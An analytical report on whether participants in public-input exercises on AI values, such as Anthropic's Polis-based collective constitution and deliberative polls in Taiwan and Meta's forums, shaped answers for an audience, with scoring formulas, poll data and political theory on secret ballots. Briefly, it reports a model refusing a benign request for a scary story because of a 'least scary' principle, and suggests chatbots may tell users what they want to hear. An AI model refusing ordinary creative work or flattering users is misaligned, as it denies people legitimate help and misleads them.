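The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults representative of the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Huang and colleagues report that in pilot runs without this condition, people got confused and submitted off-topic text.

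Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, the organisers let people add a statement only after they had voted on 30 others, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The organisers took the most widely supported of these and merged similar ones to produce 75 principles.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's principles and the other using 58 the company had compiled. The two did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the public model gave less biased answers in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes.

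One public principle was to choose the response that is "least scary". When Huang and colleagues asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the other model wrote one about a girl home alone at night. This is only one example, from prompts chosen to bring out differences, but it suggests that one line in a constitution can change how a model responds to users. Someone who agreed that a chatbot shouldn't be scary may not have meant that it should refuse to write scary stories.

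When the Collective Intelligence Project announced the results, it expressed hope that communities around the world would train models on their own values. A follow-up, collect-intel's *Open-Source Collective Constitutional AI (OSCCAI)*, offers software for this. Its developers warn that the project description is partly AI-written and not canonical, so it is weak evidence of the project's progress.

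### Who could see what

Organisers who use Polis can let people take part anonymously, have them log in through a social media account, or connect their answers to an identity from another website (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). The 2023 organisers used random IDs instead of names.

By default, participants see a statement only after a moderator has accepted it, and its author does not learn the decision. This comes from the Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation*, a guide by the nonprofit behind Polis. The Computational Democracy Project also lists what organisers can download: every statement with an ID for its author, and every vote with the voter's ID and the time. If the 2023 exercise followed these defaults, visibility was roughly as follows:

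| | Other participants | The organisers | Anyone, after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a statement | Yes, once accepted | Yes | Yes, even if rejected |
| Who wrote it | No | Random ID only | Random ID only |
| How one person voted | No | Yes, under a random ID | Yes, under a random ID |
| Vote totals | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

Polis can show participants a live picture of the opinion groups and the most popular statements, but Huang and colleagues don't mention whether they switched this feature on. If they did, participants could have seen which statements were popular before casting their next vote, and this might have affected how they voted.

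Participants' anonymity had two small gaps. The web page had a feedback form with boxes for name and email address, and PureSpectrum presumably knew whom it had invited.

Participants' beliefs about their audience matter more than the contents of the database. The organisers introduced themselves as "a team of AI researchers" who wanted their chatbot to behave in line with the public's values. They told participants that voting would give them a part in decisions at "a leading AI lab", and that the rules came from "people like you". In the instructions, they did not name Anthropic as the developer, promise anonymity or say that the data would become public. Participants could also open a list of frequently asked questions, so some may have known more than others.

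### Strangers, moderators and the developer

A participant who wrote a statement knew that strangers would vote on it. They couldn't reply, though, and their opinions of it couldn't affect her reputation. She may still have disliked the idea of people rejecting her statement, but this is a mild form of exposure.

She had also read about 30 statements by then, and Polis does not choose these evenly. Small and colleagues give the formula for how strongly the software favours a statement:

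priority = [share agreeing × (1 − share passing) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 2^(3 − votes/5))]²

Extremity is higher for statements that help separate the opinion groups. The last factor starts at 9 for a statement with no votes and falls toward 1 as votes come in, so that new statements get shown. Because the product is squared, a statement with twice the agreement of another gets four times the weight if everything else is equal. A new writer has therefore mostly seen popular, new and divisive statements, and has some idea of what voters like. It is an audience effect if she adapts her own statement to please those voters, but not if she just copies the format.

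Across Polis, roughly ten people vote for every one who writes, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ*. The 2023 exercise, however, had more statements than participants. This is some evidence against the idea that people were too shy to write, although paid panel members may have felt they ought to contribute, and a few people could have written many of the statements.

The developer was probably the most important audience, since participants knew it would receive all their answers. But in their accountability experiment, Tetlock and colleagues found that people shift toward a listener's views mainly when they know what those views are. The organisers did not say which rules they wanted. Participants could have guessed that an AI company would like a polite and harmless chatbot, and the first voters had a further clue in the 21 seed statements, which included rules against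 racist remarks and against endorsing torture.

Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. Even so, nine of the 21 seeds reappear among the constitution's 75 principles, some merged with similar statements from participants. All nine were among the 13 seeds that the organisers had not tagged as potentially controversial. None of the eight tagged seeds was included, although a different principle, on conspiracy theories, is similar to one of them. The nine may have succeeded because they set an example for participants, or because they expressed views that most people already held, such as opposition to torture.

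### What moderation removed

The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, following criteria it had agreed with Anthropic, and removed about three quarters of them. It removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, as well as requests that training could not fulfil, such as keeping the chatbot up to date with current events. Where possible, the moderators rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. Huang and colleagues don't report how many statements fell into each category, but many were probably harmless repetitions.

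The moderators' deletions were a filter and not an audience effect, because deleting a statement does not change what its writer said. Writers might have toned down their statements for the moderators, but the instructions did not mention them.

Self-censorship and moderation can leave the same gap in a constitution. If it contains nothing harsh, perhaps nobody held harsh views, or people held them and kept quiet, or somebody submitted them and a moderator rejected them. Polis keeps rejected statements in its data, so a reader can check for moderation, but it has no record of views people kept to themselves.

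At least some participants were willing to express contentious views. One proposed that AI "should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The moderators allowed the proposal, but it failed because too few people agreed with it.

### How a statement qualified

The organisers ranked statements by group-aware consensus, a score that rewards agreement across groups that otherwise vote differently. Polis records each vote as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It then places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into groups. In 2023 it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members before the organisers removed invalid participants.

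Polis estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees with a statement and multiplies the results:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Each probability is (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2). The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted and have little effect once many people have voted. If 80 out of 100 people agree, for example, the estimate is 81/102, or 0.79, instead of 0.80. The examples below omit these additions. The lowest score of any statement included in the constitution was 0.723.

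| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Score | In the constitution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | No |
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.67 | No |

The last statement fails even though it has slightly more support overall than the one above it. Group A was nearly twice as large as group B, so about 86% of all participants would agree with each statement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the scoring deliberately lets even a small group keep a statement's score low by uniting against it. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to qualify.

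Passes count toward the total number of votes, so a pass lowers a rule's score as much as a disagreement does. A participant who passed on a rule to avoid opposing it openly therefore had the same effect on the constitution as if she had voted against it. She could help a rule she privately disliked only by voting "agree".

The scores are also not precise to three decimal places. If the votes had been spread evenly, each of the 275 statements would have received about 140, perhaps 90 from group A and 50 from group B. With so few votes, chance would typically move a score near the cut-off by about 0.05 in either direction.

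### Only uneven shifts change the list

The organisers had counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and wanted the same number in the public one, partly so that the training method would work as it had before. They went down the ranking until they had 95 ideas. The last one scored 0.723, but nobody had chosen that score as the level at which agreement becomes sufficient.

Suppose the wish to please the developer raised every score by 0.05. The cut-off would rise to 0.773, but the same 95 ideas would make the list, so the trained model would be the same. Only the reported level of consensus would be too high.

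The constitution changes if the audience favours some statements over others. For example, two rules might compete for the last place. In private, 82% of each group would support a rule that the chatbot should always be courteous, giving it a score of 0.67. A rule that it should be blunt when users are wrong would win with 86% and a score of 0.74. If being seen adds 5 percentage points to the courteous rule and nothing to the blunt one, the courteous rule wins instead, with 87% and a score of 0.76. The score rises more than the votes do because agreement goes up in both groups.

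Any audience effect would probably have been uneven, since Braghieri's students changed their answers only on sensitive topics. The cut-off was close to the median score of 0.70, so a fair number of statements probably lay just above or below it.

The public constitution includes a principle favoring responses that are understanding of people with disabilities and adaptable to their needs, and Anthropic's has no close equivalent. An audience might have contributed to this difference, since few people would want to be seen voting against such a principle. But sincere support explains the result at least as well, because participants couldn't see each other's votes and many people have a disability or know someone who does.

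An audience could also affect the groups themselves, because Polis forms them from the same votes. If people with a minority view vote with the majority, Polis may group them with people who sincerely agree, where their remaining disagreements are no longer enough to block a statement.

### Why did people agree so much?

A median score of 0.70 corresponds to about 84% agreement in each group. Huang and colleagues also calculated a polarization index for each statement:

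polarization = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|

The index is 1 when the two sides are equally large and 0 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. The median was 0.25, which means a split of about 88% to 12% if nobody passed. The researchers take the results as a sign that participants shared a good deal of common ground.

Passes can make a vote look less divided than it is. If 60% agree with a statement and 40% disagree, the index is 0.8. If half of the opponents press "pass" instead, it drops to 0.6. The researchers' adjusted version multiplies the index by the share of people who did not pass, which lowers it further, to 0.48. The lower score makes sense if people pass because they are neutral, but it hides the division if they pass to avoid an uncomfortable answer.

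The agreement has several ordinary explanations. One is that many of the statements were too general to oppose. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes instructions to choose the response that has "the most good qualities", is "as smart as possible" or is "most worthwhile". Someone who supports these in front of an audience would almost certainly support them in private too.

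Participants also never had to give up one value to get another. They could vote for a chatbot that answers "without filter" and for one that is polite in every situation, and both ideas are in the constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts for the model to resolve. Statements that did force a choice fared worse. One seed statement put the common good above individual preferences or rights, another put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither got enough agreement across the two groups.

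The constitution looks harmonious partly because the organisers picked the most popular ideas. That can't explain the median agreement, which covers all 275 statements, including those they didn't pick. But moderation could have raised the median by removing hateful statements, which most people would presumably have rejected.

People on a survey panel may also press "agree" out of habit. These participants clearly didn't always do so, since the lowest score was 0.04 and they rejected proposals such as "AI should have emotion".

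High agreement may be normal on Polis. The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, says in its FAQ that every conversation so far has produced statements that a majority, or nearly everyone, supports. An earlier exercise in Bowling Green, Kentucky, is a good example. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) lists the statements there with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement. One of them, that the city should consider traffic flow when it plans new developments, drew 656 agree votes and 20 disagree votes. People have reason to agree with that even when nobody is watching. A fairly concrete statement can therefore win near-unanimous support, although this one was among the ten most popular out of almost 900.

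Connor, a linguistic anthropologist, argues that Polis creates "illusions of consensus" because people vote on anonymous statements without context, whereas they form real opinions in their relations with others. She sees hiding participants from one another as part of the problem. A Dutch civic group tried Polis but gave it up, partly because the statements it labelled as consensus were not meaningfully connected. Connor's criticism could apply to the 2023 constitution even if every vote was sincere.

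Vague statements and the lack of trade-offs probably explain most of the agreement. Pressure from other participants is a poor explanation, since participants could not see one another's votes. A wish to please the developer is harder to rule out, but the results can be explained without it.

### What the published votes can settle

The public data include the votes and statements from before and after processing, so other researchers can check more than the organisers did. They could count how many people wrote statements, read what the moderators rejected and see which ideas only just qualified. They could also examine the passes, which Huang and colleagues left for others to analyse. If people passed unusually often on sensitive statements, that would be a reason to suspect an audience effect, but they might also have been unsure what to think.

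Huang and colleagues did not test for an audience effect, and Connor's critique does not reanalyse their votes. Reanalysing these data alone could not settle the question, because every participant voted under the same conditions. Measuring an effect would require comparing them with a similar group that believed something different about who would see the answers. The data also omit any rule that a participant thought of but decided not to submit.

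## Who sees what participants say in assemblies and deliberative polls on AI?

The voters behind the 2023 constitution never met. In most other public exercises on AI, participants talk to one another, and a company or ministry is waiting for the results. No published AI exercise appears to have randomly assigned some participants to answer in view of others and the rest to answer in private, so nobody has measured an audience effect in one. The next best approach is to check who could see or hear each answer and whether the results suggest that this mattered.

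In this table, "not stated" means that the organisers' report does not mention the point.

| Exercise | Did participants hear or see one another? | Names or faces shown? | Final answers private? | Transcripts published? | Sponsor or company present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-prioritisation pilot, online vote (US, June 2023) | No, they only read one another's statements | Not stated | Not stated | No discussion took place | OpenAI had agreed to respond to the results |
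| Same pilot, roundtable | Yes | Not stated | No private vote mentioned | Yes | Yes, OpenAI attended |
| Meta forum on chatbots (October 2023) | Yes, in small groups | Unclear | Individual answers, privacy unclear | Unclear | Meta sponsored it, attendance unclear |
| Taiwan's assembly on information integrity (March 2024) | They heard one another, the rest is not stated | Not stated | Individual answers, privacy not stated | Live transcription, publication not stated | The digital ministry commissioned it, attendance not stated |
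| Meta forum on AI agents (October 2024) | Yes, they deliberated | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Meta ran it with Stanford, attendance unclear |
| Industry-wide forum on AI agents (November 2025) | Yes, they deliberated | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Six companies took part, attendance unclear |

In Stanford's earlier deliberative polls, participants did not see each other's questionnaires, so the same is probably true of the polls on AI. The table does not show whether participants believed their answers were hidden from the sponsor.

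### A vote among strangers, then a meeting with OpenAI

In the 2023 pilot, 1,000 people, representative of the US population in age, gender, income and region, were asked which AI risks they wanted developers to measure and reduce. Over two weeks, they compared pairs of statements and picked the one that mattered more to them, and they could add their own. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) ranks the 136 statements that passed moderation by how often each one won. The top statement was about relying too much on AI systems that people don't understand, and the second was about the need for sufficient regulation. A proposal to drop regulations and let the technology "run wild" came last.

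Because participants chose between pairs of statements, they could not politely agree with every one, as voters on the constitution could. An audience could still influence the choice if one statement sounded more respectable. The recruitment message said that the results would inform decisions at leading AI labs and that the researchers wanted to build AI in line with the public's values. Someone who wanted to please a civic group might well favour regulation, but someone who wanted to please an AI company might not, so the ranking does not obviously reflect a wish to please OpenAI.

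The moderators removed statements that nobody could act on, and they give the example of one saying that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. Participants therefore could not vote for the answer that a developer would probably like least. This restriction came from moderation, not from an audience effect, and there is no sign that OpenAI asked for it. According to the online magazine Democracy Technologies, the organisers took no money from the developers and kept editorial control.

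OpenAI also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, who would have had more reason than the representative sample to think of the company as their audience. But a difference between the two groups' votes would be weak evidence of an audience effect, because people who already use ChatGPT may want different things from it.

Participants were far more exposed in the roundtable, where six of them spoke with OpenAI. More than 300 of the 1,000 participants had offered to take part in further conversations, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. The organisers contacted the first few, talked to each for 15 to 30 minutes, and chose six for the roundtable. Their report links to a transcript.

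The six complimented the company but also raised concerns about AI. One, who used ChatGPT daily, worried about a new kind of dependency and saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another feared that people would lose control over their lives if governments relied on AI for decisions. Overreliance had just topped the public ranking, so concern about it may have been the respectable position at that table, even though it sounds candid. The six were also eager volunteers who had already passed an interview, so an audience would probably be less likely to silence them than most other people.

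### Taiwan's groups of ten

In March 2024, Taiwan held an online deliberative poll on how large platforms should use AI against false information. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. The organisers selected a sample from these, and 447 people attended, in 44 groups of about ten. *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes software from Stanford that managed speaking time, set the order of speakers, encouraged quieter people and transcribed the discussion live.

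These features help shy participants get a turn, but they also make silence more noticeable. Someone with an unpopular opinion can usually let others talk. When software keeps inviting her to speak and displays who has spoken, she has to say something or visibly decline. Participants seem to have liked the system, rating it 8.47 out of 10 for giving everyone an opportunity to take part. But this rating measures access to the discussion, and a participant could have plenty of chances to speak without feeling free to say what she thought.

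Each group also chose two questions to put to a panel of experts. Audrey Tang, who headed the ministry at the time, later said that participants had to convince the nine others at their table before an idea could go further. If so, a participant whose view no one else shared would have had trouble getting it to the experts, even if she was willing to defend it. Participants could, however, answer the questionnaires without convincing anyone.

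The ministry's report does not mention what participants were told about the privacy of these forms. But the analysts compared each person's answers before and after the event, so they could link the two forms, which means the answers were at best confidential.

### Forums sponsored by AI companies

Meta, which develops its own chatbots, sponsored the October 2023 forum. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, designed and delivered it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 1,545 participants (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Navigating the Future of AI*) came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and discussed questions such as how human-like a chatbot should be and which sources it should use. Stanford researchers also wrote the analysis, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

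Having a university analyse the answers gives some protection, provided participants know about it. Broxmeyer (2024), writing for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, said the company was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could benefit.

A year later, Meta and Stanford held another forum, this time on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* lists the forum's two questions as how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact. An unofficial copy of Meta's list of forums gives 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Because the first question covers how agents should be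 proactive but not whether they should be, a participant who would rather they weren't has to challenge the question in front of her group, which takes more courage than choosing among the options.

The November 2025 forum had 503 participants in India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the other companies involved. In the accountability experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people shifted toward the views of a listener when they knew what those views were. Six companies in different businesses may be harder to please than one, because participants can't easily guess what they all want to hear. But participants might assume that all six want people to trust AI agents, in which case having more sponsors would not make guessing harder.

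The Collective Intelligence Project advised this forum, and in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* it describes a related round of its Global Dialogues, on how much people are willing to trust agents. Two other recent exercises had no such central group of sponsors. Stanford's US deliberation of October 2025 dealt with AI policy, and the 61 people at the 2026 meeting in Oxford voted through Polis. People at a meeting like that can often see one another while their votes stay hidden.

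### Do opinions move toward the respectable answer?

Taiwan's ministry published the most detailed data on how answers changed. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted 6 or more as agreement. The "before" column is the final figure minus the published change.

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large platforms should have to disclose their algorithms for analysing content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |
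| The government should suspend AI systems that violate information-integrity standards | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| The government should heavily fine platforms whose use of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| AI has a positive impact on daily life | 67.2% | 76.5% | +9.3 |
| AI has a negative impact on daily life | 16.1% | 34.9% | +18.8 |
| Trust in the digital ministry | 59.0% | 68.2% | +9.2 |
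| Trust in scholars and experts | 61.4% | 71.2% | +9.8 |

Trust in the ministry rose, but trust in scholars rose slightly more, and trust in people in the community rose by 8.2 points. The ministry had commissioned the event, so participants may have rated it higher out of politeness. They may also have been polite about everyone the form mentioned, though they had less reason to be polite about people in the community, who were not running the event. Or they may have felt more trusting after a pleasant afternoon.

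The largest change was in the opposite direction. Transparency is easy to support in public, and participants overwhelmingly supported it before they discussed it, but support then fell by a third. Perhaps an expert or a fellow participant pointed out that disclosure could help people who spread false information evade detection, but the ministry does not give a reason. In its summary, it says that attitudes became more cautious and less extreme.

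Participants in Meta's 2023 forum may have answered favorably to please their sponsor. *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News story, reports that the share of the 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% before the forum to more than half afterwards, which is presumably what Meta hoped for. However, the belief that AI has a positive impact on daily life also grew in Taiwan, where no AI company sponsored the event. So a wish to please a company isn't needed to explain such a change, although the questions may have differed and a ministry that promotes AI could be an audience too.

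As with the poll in Sofia, even a consistent shift toward respectable answers could come from learning or persuasion. A shift away from those answers doesn't rule out an audience effect either. If learning lowered support for disclosure by 35 points and a wish to look responsible raised it by 7.5, the net effect would be the published change of −27.5 points.

An audience effect can also be present without producing any shift. The same organisers receive the first and last forms, so participants may feel equal pressure from them both times. Suppose 75% privately wanted disclosure before the event and 48% afterwards, and a wish to please the ministry added 8 points each time. The forms would show 83% and 56%, almost exactly what Taiwan reported. The 27-point drop would be accurate, but both percentages would be too high. This would mislead an AI developer who wanted to know how many people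 support a rule, and a researcher studying only opinion change would not notice the error.

### What people write when they are alone

If audiences matter in these exercises, people should state somewhat different values in an individual survey. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany in March 2024. Participants took part online, and in the US survey no question asked for information that could identify them. They rated how important four features were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 to 7:

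| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safeguards against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

People wanted a service that works and does no harm more than one that improves society. Nobody asked them to answer in front of an audience, but they might have said the same thing there. Bias reduction still scored well above the midpoint of 4 in both countries, so the pattern doesn't suggest private hostility to respectable goals. People who supported free speech more strongly also tended to rate safety and bias reduction as more important, so a participant who praises free speech along with these goals in an assembly isn't necessarily trying to please two audiences.

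*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed free-text answers from 1,500 people from 75 countries, who were asked to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave. About 49% asked for truthfulness, while most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers. People who asked for truthfulness wanted different things, such as sources, expert opinion or unpopular views. Some people requested guardrails and others rejected them.

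This looks like much less agreement than in the 2023 constitution, where typical statements got over 80%. Most of the difference probably comes from the format. People can agree with one click that a chatbot should be polite, but here they had to think of politeness unprompted and decide to include it in an answer that averaged 40 words. The coding is also uncertain, because two people who independently classified a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

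These two surveys show how much the question matters. Americans who were asked to rate accuracy gave it an average of 6 out of 7, but only about half of the people in the other survey brought up truthfulness themselves. Both groups answered individually, so the presence of other participants can't explain the difference. A gap between a survey and an assembly therefore tells us little about the audience's effect, since different questions could also produce it.

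OpenAI's 2025 public-input survey on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, is closer in subject to the assemblies. It grew out of a longer effort that included a team, announced in *Collective Alignment* in 2024, to collect outside input and use it to shape the behaviour of the company's models. Participants in such a survey don't answer in front of one another, but the company still sees their answers, so the survey is a poor substitute for a private answer if they know who is asking.

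The best available match is between Meta's 2023 forum and the survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, since both included Americans and Germans and took place only five months apart. But the forum was about rules for chatbots, and the survey was about what people look for when choosing a service. Forum participants had also learned about the subject and agreed to a long discussion, while the US survey took about five minutes. The other pairs match less well because Taiwan's poll concerned platforms and false information, the OpenAI pilot ranked risks in one country, and the open-ended survey reached English-speaking online workers around the world. A difference between any two of these results could come from the question, the sample, the date or the discussion, so comparing them would not isolate the audience's effect.

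### When a deliberative poll becomes the standard

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use deliberative polls in *DeliberationBench* to judge whether chatbots influence people in a good way. They reason that people can disagree about which opinions a chatbot should encourage but still accept that a balanced discussion is a fair way to change someone's mind. They therefore count it in a chatbot's favour if it shifts people's opinions in the same direction as such discussions do.

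The experiment used 65 policy proposals from four US deliberative polls, including Meta's 2023 forum. In it, 4,088 Americans rated some of these, chatted with one of six language models, and then rated the proposals again. Three quarters were assigned to discuss the policy topic and the rest to discuss travel. The experiment randomised the model, the topic and the type of conversation, but not who could see the answers.

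Opinions shifted in broadly similar directions in the chats and in the polls. The travel conversations did not produce similar shifts, so discussing the topic seems to have caused them. People chatting with a language model had no fellow participants to impress, so group pressure is unlikely to fully explain the shifts in the polls. This evidence isn't conclusive, because chatbots' replies may also lean towards positions that sound respectable, and researchers received the answers in both cases.

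The polls and the chats differed in other results. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on the 0-to-10 scale in the polls but barely changed in the chats. The overall spread of opinions, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 in the chats, though the rise was not significantly different from that in the travel group. The fall in the polls is tiny, equivalent to 0.013 on a 0-to-1 scale, the same as the average in the study of 21 earlier deliberative polls.

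Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may have failed to bring the parties together because they tell users what they want to hear. Another possible explanation is an audience effect, in which people who have just spent hours with members of the other party moderate their answers out of courtesy. But poll participants also read balanced briefings and questioned experts, while the chats lasted ten minutes on average. Either difference could explain the result even if courtesy played no part.

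If the polls contain an audience effect, it also affects the benchmark. Suppose that learning about a proposal lowers support by 0.2 points, but the presence of others raises it by 0.6. The poll shows a rise of 0.4. A chatbot that gives users the same information would lower their support by 0.2 and score worse for it. A chatbot that nudged people toward whatever sounds admirable would score better. An audience effect that raised support for every proposal by the same amount would distort the benchmark less, because a correlation depends on how much support changes for some proposals relative to others.

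Hewitt and colleagues warn against using their benchmark as a training target and discuss several of its limits, including the choice of briefing materials and the age of the polls. They do not discuss whether participants adjusted their answers to please a sponsor. This concern is most concrete for Meta's forum, which supplied six of the 12 topics, because Meta's Llama 4 Scout was one of the six models tested. There is no sign that this helped Llama, since all six models shifted opinions in much the same way. The researchers recommend looking closely at cases where a model departs from the polls in a way that benefits its developer. If participants did adjust their answers to please a sponsor, cases where the model and the poll both favour the company would need the same attention.

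## Should AI developers use the values people state in public or in private?

People might state better values when others are watching, so an audience effect in deliberative polls would not automatically make the polls a poor standard for chatbots.

Suppose 80% of participants endorse a rule for a chatbot when their group can see their answers, but only 60% do so on an anonymous form. A developer with both figures would have to choose between them. Political theorists have disagreed for more than 150 years about whether to treat people's private answers as their real views and the difference as politeness. The theorists discussed here wrote about elections, so applying their arguments to chatbots is this report's inference.

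### The case for the visible answer

Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that people should normally vote in public. He reasoned that a vote gives voters power over others, so they hold it in trust and must use it for the common good, as jurors must. He thought a secret ballot would teach voters that they have no such duty to their neighbours, because their neighbours aren't allowed to know how they vote.

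Mill thought that many voters have "two sets of preferences", one on private grounds and one on public grounds, and that they want to admit only to the second. On this view, both the 60% and the 80% could reflect sincere answers, because people may be answering different questions. On the form they say what would suit them, and in front of the group they say what would be right for everyone.

Publicity can also help people who resist the majority. Someone who expects blame for an unpopular vote has to work out her reasons in advance, and Mill wrote that "Nothing has so steadying an influence as working against pressure." He accepted secrecy where a powerful few could punish voters, as in the late Roman republic, but he believed English landlords and employers had lost most of that power.

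More than a century later, Brennan and Pettit questioned in *Unveiling the Vote* whether a secret ballot reveals what voters want. They imagine a middle-class man who would be $12,000 better off if George Bush beat Michael Dukakis. On generous assumptions, his vote has a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the election, so voting for Bush is worth $1 to him. If his friends admire concern for the poor, being able to tell them truthfully that he voted for Dukakis may be worth more. His friends can therefore influence his vote even though nobody sees his ballot.

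This argument is somewhat weaker for AI exercises, because they are much smaller than national elections. If a statement in the 2023 constitution exercise received 50 votes from the smaller opinion group, one person switching from "disagree" to "agree" would have raised that group's agreement by 2 percentage points. But most participants probably had much less than $12,000 at stake in how a chatbot behaves.

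Brennan and Pettit want people to vote for what they judge best for everyone. They think open voting encourages this because voters would need "discursively defensible" choices, which they could argue others in their position should also make. A voter who says that a policy suits her has no answer to someone who replies that it harms the country. Under their proposal, people voting for different candidates might walk to different booths in view of others at the polling station, and officials would keep no record of individual votes.

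Brennan and Pettit respond to the objection that, if votes were public, people would vote for whatever their friends approve of. They reply that in a pluralistic society most people have friends who disagree with one another, so anyone who tries to please them all will probably get caught. They make an exception for closed, homogeneous communities, and they would keep the secret ballot where intimidation persists.

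Randomly chosen participants who have just met are fairly close to the varied audience that Brennan and Pettit have in mind. But the research on accountability suggests that the argument is much weaker once participants know one another's opinions.

Another argument for the visible answer is that some preferences shouldn't count. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, starts from a problem for theories that judge outcomes only by how well they satisfy people's wants. Such theories can't distinguish a starving person's satisfaction at getting food from a sadist's at getting his way. The usual solution is to give people rights, which block certain outcomes however many people want them. Goodin prefers to filter the inputs, so that nasty preferences are never counted. As Elster describes it, people do this filtering through self-censorship. For example, a participant in an assembly may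 keep quiet about a wish she couldn't defend to the others.

### The case for the private answer

In *Open Voting in General Elections*, Manin doubts that open voting would make people answer to the public as a whole. If anyone could look up anyone else's vote, people would mostly look up those they know. A voter would then answer to her friends, relatives, colleagues and neighbours, and there is no reason to think they are less selfish or better informed than she is. Manin adds that candidates could check whether people had voted as agreed in a bargain, and that people with more resources would gain influence over those with fewer. Brennan and Pettit's proposal avoids a searchable record, but it also relies on friends and associates asking questions.

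In an assembly on AI, the audience is usually a table of strangers, a moderator and perhaps a sponsor. Mill himself thought secrecy might be the lesser evil where publicity would make voters answer to a powerful person, such as a landlord, whose interests conflict with the public's. The comparison is limited because an AI company can't evict participants, but the company has a commercial interest in what they say, which fellow participants usually don't.

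In *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, Lever (2007) rejects compulsory open voting even when nobody threatens or bribes voters. She considers voting a right that helps define what a citizen is, and argues that Mill confuses voters with legislators. Legislators have considerable power over others and should answer for it, whereas a single vote rarely changes anything. Making a voter defend her choice could humiliate her for a mistake that did almost no harm. Lever also expects open voting to deter people whose views are not "familiar, bland and conventional enough to pass unchallenged".

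A weakness of using an audience as a filter is that people hide unpopular views as well as indefensible ones. A man who agreed with Mill that married women should have the right to own property, but whose friends found the idea ridiculous, would have had as much reason to keep quiet as a man who had sold his vote.

A preference can also be good without being a person's own. Elster separates the morality of a preference, which depends on its content, from its autonomy, which depends on how the person came to have it. He counts conformity among the influences that reduce autonomy. If a participant comes to want a kinder chatbot only because everyone around her does, her new preference may be good, but the developer learns more from it about the group than about her.

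Private answers aren't necessarily autonomous either. Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and so decides that they are sour. Someone who has given up hope of online privacy might similarly write on a secret form that she doesn't mind a chatbot storing her conversations.

Publicity may also make people's reasons worse. *Deliberative Democracy and the Secret Ballot* (Uhrenfeldt, 2019) draws this point from the political theorist Simone Chambers, who argued in 2004 that speakers who want to please as many people as possible, or to look decisive, will offer reasons with broad appeal and little substance. She calls this plebiscitary reason and associates it with manipulation, pandering and maintaining an image.

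Chambers also points out that a self-interested reason can be well thought out and a public-spirited one shallow. A patient who explains carefully why she needs blunt answers about her illness has given a good reason, although it concerns only herself. "AI should benefit all of humanity" is public-spirited but gives a developer almost no guidance. Other reasons are unselfish but hard to share, for example because they depend on a religious view that the listeners reject. In public, the patient and the religious believer may both keep their reasons to themselves, and the group would be worse off for not hearing them.

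### Does secret voting fit with public discussion?

Deliberative democrats hold that citizens should justify political decisions to one another with reasons that everyone bound by those decisions could accept. Uhrenfeldt writes that Bart Engelen and Thomas Nys argued in 2013 that secret voting conflicts with this ideal. In their view, it removes voters' incentive to justify themselves, encourages them to treat voting as a private act, and has something deceitful about it.

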